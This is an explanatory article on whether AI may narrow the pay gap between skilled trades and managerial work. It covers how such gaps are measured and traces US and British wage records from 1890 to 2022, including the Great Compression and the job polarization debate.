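# AI and the pay gap between skilled trades and managerial work

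## Who the two groups are and how a pay gap is measured

The pay gap between skilled trades and managerial work is the difference in earnings between workers such as electricians and plumbers and the people who plan and supervise others' work. For most of the twentieth century, new machines took over manual work and raised employers' demand for office work. Artificial intelligence (AI) is strongest at office work, such as writing, calculating and programming, so it may have the opposite effect and raise the pay of electricians, plumbers and mechanics relative to that of clerks, analysts and managers. The idea has spread beyond economists. Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* (2025) reports that Mike Rowe, a television host whose foundation pays for trade scholarships, told a summit in July 2025 that AI was coming for the coders and not for the welders or the plumbers. AFP's *Job Forever* (2026) cites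 a 2026 survey by the payroll company ADP in which only 22 percent of people aged 27 to 39 who use AI several times a week thought their jobs were safe from elimination. Hsu's *She went to college to become a social worker* (2026) reports that trade apprenticeships were drawing in college graduates by November 2026.

Much of this talk is about job security rather than pay. Fore (2026), in *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*, reported that leaders at Ford and the workwear maker Carhartt expect AI to assist manual workers and leave industry still needing to fill 1.7 million skilled jobs a year. That could all happen without raising an electrician's wage relative to a manager's. Payscale's *The skilled trades are having a media moment* also argues that the best case for the trades is that software cannot do the work, and treats larger pay premiums as a separate claim. Accounts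 of pay itself conflict. Alter (2026), in *should we tell our kids to become bricklayers?*, quotes the journalist Annie Lowrey, who wrote in The Atlantic that early-career blue-collar workers in many regions make six figures. Smith (2026), who started as an apprentice more than thirty years ago, replies to such stories in *So You Think You Could Be An Electrician?* that college graduates still earn more, and that the trades' gains around the COVID pandemic were brief and went mostly to a few subtrades. Some of the disagreement arises because people compare different workers or different kinds of pay.

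### The groups and their tasks

Skilled trades are manual jobs that need long training, such as electrician, plumber, welder and mechanic. Older US censuses call these workers craftsmen. They are a minority of blue-collar workers. Smith guesses that the median blue-collar worker is an Amazon delivery driver earning roughly $40,000 a year. The median for plumbers was $63,800 in May 2025, according to a federal figure cited in *Plumbing or college* (Nordqvist, 2026). Nordqvist cautions that the figure also covers industrial pipefitters and steamfitters, and that no apprentice should expect to start on it.

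Managerial work means planning, coordinating and supervising the work of others, such as running a factory's daily operations. Federal statisticians sort American jobs using a common list of definitions, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Nearly every manager's entry begins with "plan, direct, or coordinate", both in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Preliminary 2018 SOC Detailed Definitions* (2016), a draft of the current list, and in the final text that the Office of Management and Budget (2017) compiled.

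The management category classifies some jobs in unexpected ways, which affects the pay figures. Farmers and ranchers count as managers, but management consultants and project management specialists do not, even though a project specialist may spend the day on schedules, staffing and budgets. The supervisor of a repair crew is in the same major group as the crew's mechanics, while someone who manages a plumbing contractor's projects is a construction manager. An electrician who is promoted to running projects therefore moves from the trades' average to the managers'. If the best-paid electricians are the ones who move, the official figures understate what people who start in a trade can go on to earn.

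Office work is a broader category than management. It covers work done mainly with words, numbers and other symbols, from payroll to law. Most managers do office work, but they are a minority of office workers.

Economists describe all these jobs by their tasks. A routine task follows explicit rules that a programmer could write down; a non-routine task needs judgment or adaptation to changing surroundings. A second sorting, which Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, apply to US occupations back to 1850, separates manual, cognitive and interpersonal tasks. Crossing the two gives six boxes:

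| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Welding the same joint on an assembly line | Rewiring an old house |
| Cognitive | Posting invoices to a ledger | Forecasting next year's sales |
| Interpersonal | Reading customers a telephone script | Settling a dispute between two crews |

Every job combines several types of task. An electrician's work is mostly non-routine and manual, with some cognitive work (finding the fault) and some dealing with customers. A manager's is mostly non-routine, split between cognitive and interpersonal tasks. A payroll clerk does routine cognitive work, and a junior financial analyst does a mixture that leans toward the non-routine. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) uses a simpler scale that runs from manual to cognitive, since those two skills together make up 88 percent of the skill requirements in its data. On that scale, the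 jobs most exposed to earlier automation relied heavily on manual skill, while the jobs most exposed to AI rely heavily on cognitive skill. Exposure here means the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not any employer uses it.

The line between routine and non-routine tasks no longer marks what computers can do. According to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), this is because generative AI, which produces text, images or code, picks up implicit rules from large amounts of data, so nobody has to write the rules down first. Drafting an analyst's report was a non-routine task, and software can now do much of it. The paper suggests sorting tasks as simple or complex instead, according to the knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. The old line still matters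 more for the trades. Rewiring a house is hard to automate because every house differs and because something has to handle the wire, which even a better language model can't do.

Managers, junior office workers and college graduates are overlapping groups, and debates about AI and wages often treat them as interchangeable. The best-recorded wage premium in the United States is the college wage premium, which compares the pay of workers with a college degree to that of workers with only a high school diploma. It is a poor measure of the pay gap between managers and electricians, because the college group also includes analysts, nurses and teachers, and the high school group includes drivers, warehouse staff and shop assistants as well as many tradespeople.

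The graduate premium and the managerial premium can move in opposite directions. Suppose an office employs one manager at $90,000 and three junior analysts at $60,000, all graduates, while an electrician elsewhere also earns $60,000. AI takes over much of the analysts' work, and their pay drops to $52,000. The manager now gets more done, and the manager's pay rises to $99,000. Average graduate pay in the office falls from $67,500 to $63,750, which cuts the graduates' premium over the electrician from 12.5 percent to about 6 percent. The manager's premium over the same electrician grows from 50 percent to 65 percent. A fall in the graduate premium is therefore not reliable evidence about managers' pay.

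### Ratios, logs and real pay

Take a manager on $90,000 and an electrician on $60,000. The ratio of their pay is 1.5, which is a premium of 50 percent. Economists more often report the log gap, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two wages:

ln(90,000) − ln(60,000) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

If the electrician's pay rises to $66,000 and the manager's stays the same, the ratio falls to 1.36 and the log gap to 0.31. The fall of 0.095 is the logarithm of 1.10, the electrician's 10 percent raise. The main advantage of logs is that the change in the gap equals the difference between the two groups' growth rates, measured in logs, whatever the starting wages. The log gap is also 0.405 from either side, whereas the manager earns 50 percent more than the electrician and the electrician earns 33 percent less than the manager. For small gaps the log figure is close to the percentage, so 0.05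 means about 5 percent, but for large gaps it understates how much more the higher earner makes, as 0.405 does here. Dollar gaps mislead because they widen even when both people get the same percentage raise. If both get 10 percent, the gap grows from $30,000 to $33,000 and the ratio does not change.

All of these are measures of relative pay. Real pay is what a wage buys after inflation, and it can change differently from the pay gap. Suppose prices also rise 10 percent in the year of the electrician's raise. The electrician on $66,000 can buy only what $60,000 bought before, and the manager, still on $90,000, can buy about 9 percent less. The gap has narrowed, but neither is better off. The gap can also widen while both people's real pay rises. A prediction that AI will narrow the gap therefore does not imply that plumbers will live better.

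A group's average pay can also change because its membership changes. If firms stop hiring 23-year-old analysts, the average pay of the remaining graduates rises even though no one has had a raise. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor, 2011) adjusts for this when measuring the college premium. Using a large household survey, it regresses the log weekly wages of full-time, full-year workers on schooling, work experience and race, separately for men and women in each year from 1963 to 2008. The reported premium is adjusted for composition, so it does not change just because the workforce grows older or more female. Newspaper comparisons between plumbers and graduates usually rely on raw median pay by occupation, which has no such adjustment.

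### What the wage figures leave out

The median wage is what the person in the middle earns, while the mean is total wages divided by the number of people, so a few very high earners pull it up. The choice between them matters most for managers, whose top salaries are far above the typical one. For all US jobs in May 2025, the median was $50,980 and the mean was $69,770, according to Wagedex (2026), a site that compiles federal wage data. If AI raises pay for a small number of executives but not for other managers, the mean gap with the trades will widen and the median gap will not.

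Whether plumbers look prosperous or ordinary depends just as much on which workers the benchmark covers. Those two numbers come from a federal survey of employers that includes part-time workers. A separate household survey covers only full-time employees, and Wagedex gives its median for the third quarter of 2026 as $1,232 a week, or about $64,064 over a year. The plumbers' $63,800 is 25 percent above the employer survey's median but slightly below the household survey's. About a year of wage growth explains some of the difference between the two medians, but most of it comes from including part-time workers.

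The employer survey is the standard source for pay by occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note* defines wages in the survey to include base pay, hazard pay, commissions, production bonuses and tips, but not overtime, shift premiums, other bonuses or the cost of benefits. For most jobs, the annual wage is the hourly rate times 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week for 52 weeks.

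These rules can distort the pay gap in either direction. An electrician on $60,000 earns $28.85 an hour. Ten hours of overtime a week at time and a half, for fifty weeks, adds about $21,600 that the survey excludes. Counting it lowers the ratio of the manager's $90,000 to the electrician's pay from 1.5 to 1.10. But the manager may have a year-end bonus that the survey also excludes, or may work 50 hours a week for the same salary, which makes the manager's hourly pay 1.2 times the electrician's base rate. Annual pay depends on both hourly pay and hours worked, but a claim about how employers value a skill concerns hourly pay.

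The bureau also excludes the self-employed and the owners of unincorporated firms. The plumbers' median therefore omits a plumber who works alone under their own name but includes one who incorporates and draws a salary. The timing of the data also makes an effect of AI harder to detect. The May 2025 estimates pool six rounds of survey responses going back to November 2022, with older wages adjusted to the current date. Pooling makes the estimates for small occupations more stable but obscures sudden changes in a single trade.

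Annual wage figures leave out the cost of getting into the job. Smith puts the average net price of tuition and fees for in-state students at public colleges at under $2,500 a year in 2024, much less than the sticker price, though living costs and student debt are extra. The larger cost is usually the earnings a student gives up. If an apprentice earns an average of $40,000 a year for four years while a student earns nothing, the apprentice finishes $160,000 ahead. A graduate who then earns $30,000 a year more than the apprentice catches up in a little over five years, ignoring tax, tuition and interest. At $24,000 a year more, it takes nearly seven. Smith also cites research estimating that the gain from finishing a degree, after accounting for selection, is often hundreds of thousands of dollars over a career.

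Some of a tradesperson's wage is payment for the risk of physical injury, while almost none of a manager's is. Smith broke both heels in a construction accident at 20. A study that Alter quotes found 105 overexertion injuries with days off work per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 across construction.

### Two meanings of the mid-century pattern

People who expect AI to change these gaps often say it will reverse, or restore, the mid-twentieth-century pattern. This description has two opposite meanings.

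Machines replaced manual tasks, and the better-educated, better-paid jobs gained. According to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of work by Liu and colleagues, new technology that affected cognitive tasks went with growing employment in those jobs until that pattern ended around 1960. This finding is about how many people employers wanted in each occupation, not wages.

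The second meaning concerns pay. In the 1940s the gaps between high and low earners in the United States narrowed sharply, in what economic historians call the Great Compression, and they stayed fairly narrow for about three decades. So workshop pay held up well against office pay even while technology favored office work. Technology changes the demand for each skill, but wages also depend on how many people have that skill and on the rules and bargains that set pay.

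AI might reverse the first pattern by replacing cognitive tasks, where earlier machines replaced manual ones. If it does, the pressure on wages would favor the trades, and pay gaps might come to resemble those of 1955. But technology would be doing the opposite of what it did in 1955, and AI would not bring back the other forces that kept pay gaps narrow then.

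## Pay records, 1890 to 1980

The US census first recorded people's earnings in 1940. For earlier decades, economic historians use payroll surveys, union wage scales and salary lists, most of which give one average wage for an occupation. Margo (1999) explains in *The History of Wage Inequality in America, 1820 to 1970* that nearly all research on those years compares average pay in skilled and unskilled jobs. Researchers who do this have to assume that pay gaps between occupations moved in step with pay gaps within them.

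The old records cover clerks and craftsmen fairly well but managers poorly. Clerks are a better stand-in for managers at the start of the period than later, because almost all nineteenth-century clerks were men, many handled accounts and some management, and Margo describes them as on a fast track to senior positions. Clerks earned about as much relative to laborers in the 1890s as in the 1850s.

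### Clerks and craftsmen before 1940

In the 1920s, the economist Paul Douglas published the earliest series on office pay. It covered clerks, typists, bookkeepers and lower-level managers, but not sales staff, and it showed their pay premium over manual workers falling steeply after 1900. Douglas attributed the fall mainly to schooling. Before 1900, few young Americans had the reading and arithmetic skills that office work required, and those who did were a "non-competing group" that faced little competition from other workers. Then public high schools and private commercial schools turned out large numbers of people who could type, file and keep books. Douglas also thought that the spread of machinery in factories, offices and homes had raised the demand for skilled manual workers.

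Douglas's series had two weaknesses. Women, who earned less, went from 20 percent of office workers in 1890 to 50 percent in 1930, and machine operators replaced bookkeepers who had worked by hand. Average office pay could therefore have fallen even if pay for each job had not. The series also ended in 1926, too soon to show whether the fall would last. Goldin and Katz (1999), in *Decreasing (and then Increasing) Inequality in America*, dealt with both problems by separating the figures by sex and by main office job and extending them to 1959. The fall still appeared in every group, but later than Douglas had thought. Male clerical workers earned 70 percent more than male production workers in manufacturing in 1914, 20 percent more in 1919 and 10 percent more in 1924. The premium then stayed roughly level until the Second World War.

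The table gives pay ratios from their work. The clerical rows compare male clerical workers with male production workers, and female clerical workers with female production workers. The other two rows use the average manufacturing employee as the comparison.

| Group | 1914 | 1929 | 1939 | 1949 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male clerical workers, older surveys | 1.70 | 1.13 | 1.15 | – | – |
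| Male clerical workers, census | – | – | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Female clerical workers, older surveys | 2.07 | 1.53 | 1.56 | – | – |
| Female clerical workers, census | – | – | 1.37 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| Full professors | 3.64 | 2.82 | 2.96 (1940) | 2.15 | 2.15 (1960) |
| Engineers | – | 2.25 | 2.44 | 1.95 (1946) | 1.53 (1953) |

Relative pay fell for professors and engineers as well as clerical workers. A starting engineer earned a third more than the average manufacturing worker in 1904 and about 10 percent less in 1951.

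"Production workers" included both toolmakers and people who swept the floor, though, and the pay gap between craftsmen and laborers was shrinking at the same time. Union wage scales in the building trades, which the economist Harry Ober collected for 1907 to 1947, show craftsmen's premium over laborers falling in the late 1910s and again from the late 1930s. For years, a well-known long-run series by Jeffrey Williamson and Peter Lindert seemed to show no lasting decline before the 1940s. Goldin and Katz traced this to a copying error that changed Ober's 1920 figure from 166 to 186 in the later series. Since the premium for office work fell much more sharply than the craft premium, craftsmen probably gained on clerks while laborers gained on craftsmen.

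Goldin and Katz also compared the spread of wages among male production workers in twelve manufacturing industries. In 1890, a worker at the 90th percentile, who earned more than nine-tenths of the others, made 2.81 times as much as one at the 10th percentile. By about 1940 the ratio had fallen to 2.15. In the nine industries they could follow further, the spread narrowed more than twice as much before 1940 as in the following decade, though over five decades rather than one. The 1890 data included office staff, whom Goldin and Katz removed by assuming that they all earned more than every production worker. This assumption understates the 1890 spread, so the true fall was probably larger.

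### The 1940s

Goldin and Margo (1992) named the Great Compression in their paper of that title. They found that the log difference between the wages of men at the 90th and 10th percentiles fell from 1.45 in 1940 to 1.06 in 1950. The higher earner made about 4.3 times as much as the lower one in 1940 and 2.9 times as much in 1950. By the late 1980s the gap had returned to its 1940 level. The working-paper version (Goldin and Margo 1991) gives a similar fall for white men alone, from 1.414 to 1.060.

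Pay gaps narrowed between more and less educated men, between older and younger men, and between regions and occupations. They also narrowed among men of similar education and experience, which a change in the pay premium for schooling cannot explain by itself.

Using two wage series that ran unbroken through the Depression, Goldin and Margo found that the pay of clerks and machinists relative to laborers was almost the same in the late 1930s as in the late 1920s. This suggests that the Depression had not left laborers with unusually low relative pay in 1940, and that the 1940s did more than restore the pay structure of the 1920s. Clerks' relative monthly pay did jump in the mid-1930s, but mostly because employers had cut laborers' hours more than clerks', and it fell back once hours recovered.

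The census figures show who gained. Miller (1958), in *Changes in the Industrial Distribution of Wages in the United States, 1939-1949*, found that average wages in iron and steel rose by 152 percent for laborers, 133 percent for semi-skilled operatives and 112 percent for everyone else. The gap narrowed in 112 of the 117 industries that Miller examined. Movement of workers between industries explains little of this. The best-paid fifth of men received 46.6 percent of all men's wages in 1939 and 39.8 percent in 1949, and if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1939, their share would still have fallen to 40.6 percent. (Sweden had a different experience over a longer period: *Income Inequality and Structural Transformation* (2026) attributes much of the fall in inequality there to people leaving farming, where incomes were very unequal.)

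Miller's "everyone else" category combined craftsmen with managers and professionals, because the 1940 census tables did not separate them by industry. The figures therefore show the upper half of the factory workforce losing ground to the lower half, but not whether managers lost more than craftsmen.

### Managers and craftsmen in the census

The Census Bureau's *Age and Earnings by Occupation for the United States* gives median earnings in 1969 for men who worked at least 50 weeks that year, which allows a direct comparison between skilled trades and managerial work.

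| Occupation group | Median earnings, 1969 | Ratio to craftsmen |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical workers | $11,752 | 1.35 |
| Managers and administrators | $11,747 | 1.35 |
| Sales workers | $9,454 | 1.08 |
| Craftsmen | $8,730 | 1.00 |
| Clerical workers | $7,973 | 0.91 |
| Operatives, except transport | $7,439 | 0.85 |
| Laborers, except farm | $6,135 | 0.70 |

In 1969, at the height of the narrow-gap era, the typical manager earned 35 percent more than the typical craftsman, a log gap of about 0.30. The typical male clerk earned 9 percent less than the craftsman. A young man who chose an office job over a trade would therefore typically have earned more only if he was promoted to management.

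The gap probably changed little between 1959 and 1969. According to the Census Bureau's *Occupation and Earnings of Family Heads in 1969, 1965, 1959*, the median real earnings of white married men in craft and operative jobs rose 25 percent over the decade, about as much as those of white married men in other occupations. The comparison is loose, since the "other occupations" include clerks and laborers as well as managers. It also leaves out large differences by race within the trades. In the South in 1969, white craftsmen and operatives averaged $7,100, while Black men and men of other races in the same jobs averaged $4,800, even after a 56 percent increase over the decade.

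Ratios for 1939 are not directly comparable with those for 1969. The managerial group in the censuses of that period included proprietors, such as hardware store owners, but the 1940 census recorded only wages and salaries, not income from self-employment. A ratio calculated from it therefore describes salaried managers, while the 1969 earnings include business income. The 1950 census asked about the two kinds of income separately, so researchers can compare its figures with those from either 1939 or 1969.

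The second reason is that the definition of a full year of work changed. According to Miller, census takers in 1940 converted part-time work into the equivalent number of full-time weeks, so a full-year worker had worked full time all year. In 1950 any week with some paid work counted, so the full-year group included people who regularly worked part time. This lowers the later averages, probably most for the lowest-paid jobs, so some of the change in a ratio between the two censuses comes from the new definition.

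### How a gap can narrow while technology favors office work

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen usually gets the credit for explaining pay gaps by supply and demand. *Trends in Pay Ratios* used this view to model American inequality from 1839 onward. The standard version has two kinds of labor, office workers (O) and manual workers (M), with productivities A_O and A_M. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, measures how readily employers replace one kind with the other when relative pay changes.

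If employers pay each worker the value of what one more worker of that kind would add, the office wage is proportional to A_O^((σ−1)/σ) × O^(−1/σ), and the manual wage has the same form. Dividing one by the other and taking logs gives

ln(w_O / w_M) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(O / M)]

where D stands for relative demand and equals (σ − 1) × ln(A_O / A_M). When σ is above 1, a technology that makes office workers more productive raises D. In practice D also includes anything else that makes employers want more office workers at a given wage, such as growth in banking compared with mining.

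The gap depends on the difference between demand and supply, so it can narrow even when demand for office workers is rising. Suppose σ is 2, the starting pay ratio is 1.70 and new office machines raise D by 0.30. If the number of office workers per manual worker stays the same, the log gap rises by 0.15 and the ratio goes to about 1.98. If high schools instead double the number of office workers per manual worker, ln(O / M) rises by 0.69. The log gap then changes by (0.30 − 0.69) / 2, or about −0.20, and the ratio drops to 1.40.

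Goldin and Katz's account of the first half of the twentieth century is roughly that the supply of educated workers grew faster than demand. The share of the workforce with at least a high school diploma rose fivefold between 1890 and 1940. Demand was also rising as machines took over manual tasks, and between 1909 and 1929 the industries that shifted most toward purchased electricity also shifted most toward employing office staff.

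In the 1960s, demand for managers and professionals relative to craft workers and operatives grew about as fast as relative supply. Between 1960 and 1970 the number of white married men in professional and managerial jobs rose from 7.8 million to 11.4 million, while the number in craft and operative jobs rose only from 13.3 million to 14.3 million, so ln(O / M) increased by 0.31. If relative pay was flat, as the census figures suggest, then D must also have risen by about 0.31, whatever the value of σ.

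In the 1970s, the large baby-boom generation left college and the payoff to a year of college fell. Goldin and Katz note that this was unusual because pay gaps in general did not narrow too. The college premium began to rise after 1980.

The equation's weakness is that nobody observes D. Researchers usually infer it from pay and employment, which lets the equation fit any history. Evidence for the schooling explanation therefore has to come from the supply of educated workers changing when the explanation predicts, or from differences between places that expanded their schools and places that did not.

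### Schools, wars, unions and taxes

Male clerks' pay premium over production workers fell from 70 percent in 1914 to 20 percent in 1919. Growth in schooling could not have caused such a sudden fall, because each year's high school graduates are a small addition to the workforce. During these years, war orders raised the demand for manual labor, inflation upset customary pay differences, unions gained members and the government intervened in wage setting. Schooling may, however, explain why the premium did not recover in the 1920s, when all of those pressures had eased.

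The best direct evidence comes from Iowa, whose 1915 state census asked residents about both their schooling and their income, twenty-five years before the national census did. Goldin and Katz sampled almost 60,000 people from the more than two million index cards that survive. For men aged 18 to 34, each extra year of high school was associated with about 12 percent higher earnings, and each extra year of college with about 15 percent. The payoff to schooling beyond the elementary grades was lower among Iowa men in 1939 and lower again in 1949, as expected if schools were making educated workers less scarce. Research cited by Goldin and Katz suggests that staying in school depended less on ability in 1915 than it did later, which makes it less likely that the early figure was inflated because only the ablest children stayed.

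Iowa was a leader in building high schools, so it may not represent the country. The researchers argue that the national fall was, if anything, larger, because Iowans were already well educated in 1914. This is reasonable, but the national estimate for 1914 is still based on a single state.

The main rival explanation for the narrowing in the 1940s is wage control by the National War Labor Board, a federal agency that regulated pay during the Second World War. Goldin and Margo give the board some of the credit but attribute much of the narrowing to strong demand for unskilled labor at a time when the educated workforce was growing quickly. The timing fits a wartime cause. In Miller's figures, the share of wages going to the best-paid fifth of all workers fell from 49 percent to 44 percent between 1939 and 1945 and changed little in the late 1940s. Controls can account for that drop, but they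 can't explain why the gaps stayed narrow for decades, because the board closed soon after the war.

Unions could explain both. But they lost power quickly after the First World War, and the narrower gaps lasted through the 1920s, so something else kept them narrow then. After the Second World War unions stayed strong, high schools and colleges kept expanding, and immigration was well below its level before 1914. All three would have kept the pay of laborers and craftsmen close to that of office workers, and we cannot tell from American data for the 1950s how much each contributed.

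Explanations based on executives concern a much smaller group. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco, 2024) reviews several of them. The economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez emphasize the War Labor Board's limits on executive salaries. Other researchers point to pressure from unions and to falling pay at the largest corporations. Social norms against very high salaries may have had a similar effect, though norms are hard to measure separately from the rules and bargains that accompany them. Even a large cut in company presidents' salaries would barely change the median manager's pay, which the 1969 ratio of 1.35 is based on.

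Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco also find that taxes distorted the record. They reconstructed the wages of the top 1 percent from tax returns for 1918 onward and found that this group's share stayed between 8 and 10 percent of all wages until 1939, with no long-run decline. The share fell sharply during the war, partly because the corporate tax rate began rising steeply in 1938 and many firms responded by operating as partnerships. Well-paid salaried managers who became partners counted as self-employed and disappeared from the wage statistics. They estimate that the usual figures overstate the fall in inequality in the 1940s by about 30 percent, but they still find a large compression, driven mostly by fast wage growth at the bottom.

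### Britain

Britain fought in the same two wars but expanded its schools much later, which makes it a useful comparison. The economist Guy Routh tracked the size and pay of the main occupational classes in *Occupation and Pay in Great Britain 1906–60*. *Inequality, living standards, and welfare provision* (Scott and Walker, 2022) gives comparable figures for men up to 1978. Just before the First World War, managers earned 2.13 times the average male wage, and higher professionals such as doctors and lawyers earned 3.49 times. Clerks and skilled manual workers both earned slightly more than the average, so a manager earned about twice as much as a craftsman. By 1978 higher professionals earned only 1.73 times the average, and managers' pay was also much closer to it.

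Most of this narrowing came from a fall in top pay relative to the average, since manual workers' pay had not risen much relative to it. Lindert (1998), in *Three Centuries of Inequality in Britain and America*, finds the same for total incomes in both countries, with a brief, sharp leveling in America and a gradual one in Britain. British clerks fell furthest in rank. By 1978 they earned about as much as semi-skilled workers, whereas American male clerks in 1969 still earned somewhat more than factory operatives.

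British office workers kept their prewar pay lead over manual trades until at least the late 1930s, by which time American clerks had lost most of theirs. Goldin and Katz attribute the difference to schools. Few working-class children in Britain reached secondary school between the wars, and Scott and Walker cite a 1932 estimate that, among equally able children, seven entered as fee-payers for every one who won a free place. The Education Act of 1944 made secondary education free for all, and after that the narrower pay gaps lasted.

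However, schooling cannot explain why British craftsmen lost much of their lead over laborers during the First World War, a generation before the new schools opened. The University of Sussex's *Adult male skill differentials, 1880-1950*, a table based on a 1951 study, shows that unskilled building workers earned 65 percent of the skilled rate in 1910 and 81 percent in 1920. The figure was still 74.5 percent in 1930, and by 1950 it was 84 percent. The lasting fall in office workers' premium after 1945 fits the schooling explanation better, but a new Labour government came to power in the same years, and the British figures are not enough to separate the effect of its policies from that of the schools.

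## Pay records, 1980 to 2022

In 1980, American workers with a college degree earned about 39 percent more than workers with only a high school diploma. By 2000 they earned 79 percent more, according to *What happened to the college wage premium?* (McKay 2025, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). The college premium has hardly changed since. Managers' pay also rose faster than that of craftsmen and factory workers before 2000, although changes in the official job categories make that gap harder to track.

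### The widening

The college wage premium grew for different reasons among men and women. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) uses a large household survey to follow real weekly earnings from 1961 to 2023. Male graduates' pay rose through the 1980s and 1990s, while the pay of men with only a high school diploma mostly fell from 1980 onward. Among women, pay rose for both groups, and it rose faster for graduates.

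The same split appears when workers are ranked by hourly pay. *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for higher wages, gives figures from 1979 to 2025. After inflation, the 10th-percentile wage fell 16 percent between 1979 and 1987, while the median rose 1 percent and the 90th percentile rose 8 percent. By 2000, the 10th-percentile wage was still 5 percent below its 1979 level, while the median was 7 percent above and the 90th percentile 20 percent above.

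Managers' pay is hard to compare with that of the trades over these years because the Census Bureau changed its list of occupations, so job data from before and after 1983 do not match (Gittleman 1994, *Earnings in the late 1980's*). Official figures for 1980 therefore give no ratio comparable with later ones. The best earlier benchmark is the 1969 pay of male managers and craftsmen, which the 1970 census recorded.

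A later change in the list of occupations also had a large effect on the recorded pay of managers. In 1999 the median for "executive, administrative, and managerial" workers was $792 a week, or 1.44 times the median for all full-time employees, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median usual weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers*. On the newer list, the median for "management occupations" in 2000 was $937, or 1.63 times the overall median. This 18 percent increase came largely from the change in who was counted. The older group had 15 million workers, including accountants and other specialists whom statisticians later moved to other categories, and the newer one had 10 million.

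The newer list has the advantage of separating construction and repair from factory work. The table uses median weekly pay from the Census Bureau's *Full-Time Wage and Salary Workers*, in its 2008 *Statistical Abstract*.

| Group | Weekly pay, 2000 | Managers' pay as a multiple, 2000 | Weekly pay, 2006 | Managers' pay as a multiple, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | $937 | 1.00 | $1,127 | 1.00 |
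| Installation, maintenance and repair | $628 | 1.49 | $742 | 1.52 |
| Construction and extraction | $580 | 1.62 | $619 | 1.82 |
| Office and administrative support | $480 | 1.95 | $572 | 1.97 |
| Factory production | $471 | 1.99 | $559 | 2.02 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | $351 | 2.67 | $406 | 2.78 |
| Food preparation and serving | $317 | 2.96 | $371 | 3.04 |

Managers earned 35 percent more than trades workers in 1969. In 2000 they earned about 50 percent more than repair workers and 60 percent more than construction workers. Their lead over factory workers grew from 58 percent to 99 percent over the same period. The gap probably widened more than these figures show, because the 2000 figures include women, who are much more common among managers than in the trades and whose lower pay reduces the managers' median. The 2000 figure for factory workers also includes machinists, whom the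 1970 census counted as craftsmen.

Construction workers' pay fell behind that of every other group in the table after 2000. Their median rose only 7 percent in six years, while consumer prices rose about 17 percent and managers' pay rose 20 percent. But the number of full-time construction employees grew by 22 percent during the housing boom, and many of the newcomers must have been less experienced than existing workers. A construction electrician's pay may therefore have held up better than the construction median suggests. Factories lost 19 percent of their full-time workers, and if the lowest-paid went first, the factory median would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

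### Computers and the middle of the pay scale

Economists first explained the widening pay gap with a theory called skill-biased technological change, in which computers make educated workers more productive and so raise the demand for them. The theory predicts that pay should grow faster at each higher level of skill. That fits the 1980s, but between 1987 and 2000 the wage at the 10th percentile rose 13 percent after inflation while the median rose only 5 percent. Wages at the top still grew faster than the median.

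David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a different account in 2003. Computers can follow explicit rules, so as their price fell, employers used them for routine tasks such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive machine work. Most of the people who had done those tasks earned mid-range wages. Managers and professionals used the cheaper information and became more valuable. Cleaning hotel rooms and serving meals were too irregular for machines to do, so those jobs survived, and some displaced clerks and machine operators moved into them. The result is job polarization, in which employment grows at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrinks in the middle.

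In this account, electricians and hotel cleaners both do non-routine manual work, but their pay differs widely. In 2000, median weekly pay was $628 for repair workers and $580 for construction workers, compared with $576 for all full-time employees. Cleaners earned $351 and food service workers $317. Between 2000 and 2006, pay rose 18 percent in repair, 17 percent in food service and 7 percent in construction.

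Training probably explains part of the difference in pay levels. A clerk who loses a job can start cleaning offices within days, which adds to the supply of cleaners and holds their wages down, but would need years of training to compete with an electrician. The trades also depend heavily on the amount of construction, which has little to do with computers. A forecast for non-routine manual work as a whole can therefore be accurate for cleaners but not for plumbers.

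Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, criticized the job polarization explanation on its timing. Middle-wage jobs, mostly in factories and clerical work, had been shrinking since at least 1950 as higher-paid occupations grew, but wage inequality began rising only at the end of the 1970s. A steady decline since 1950 is a poor explanation for a change that started almost three decades later. It also cannot easily explain why the gap between the median and 10th-percentile wage widened until about 1987 and then narrowed, since the mix of jobs did not change direction at that point.

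Mishel and colleagues also tested the steps in the argument separately. If computers changed wages by changing the demand for occupations, pay should have grown fastest in the occupations whose share of employment grew. They found little or no connection between the two when they looked at each decade. In their data, the share of low-wage jobs rose in the 1980s, the 1990s and the 2000s, but pay at the bottom rose relative to other pay only in the 1990s. Much of the growth in inequality also took place within detailed occupations, such as among accountants, and changes in the demand for occupations explain little of that growth.

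In their view, low-paid service jobs were a particular problem for the theory. Service jobs, excluding police and other public safety work, made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979. Almost all the wage growth in these jobs came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. That share grew in the 2000s, while wages fell.

Defenders of the task account reply that employment and pay need not move together, because pay also depends on how many people are looking for the work. When displaced clerks move into cleaning, employment there can rise while wages fall, as happened in the 1980s. Pay at the bottom would then rise mainly when employers are short of workers, as they were in the late 1990s. Supply may also explain the timing. Before 1980, the number of graduates grew fast enough to offset rising demand for them, and Bengali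 and colleagues confirm that this growth slowed afterward.

This reply makes the theory consistent with the wage record. But if job polarization can occur with rising, falling or flat pay at the bottom, the wage record can neither confirm nor refute the theory. Mishel and colleagues were right that counting jobs by occupation is a weak guide to wages, but they did not show that computers had no effect on pay. Computers may also have changed the tasks within an accountant's job, and a count of accountants would not show that.

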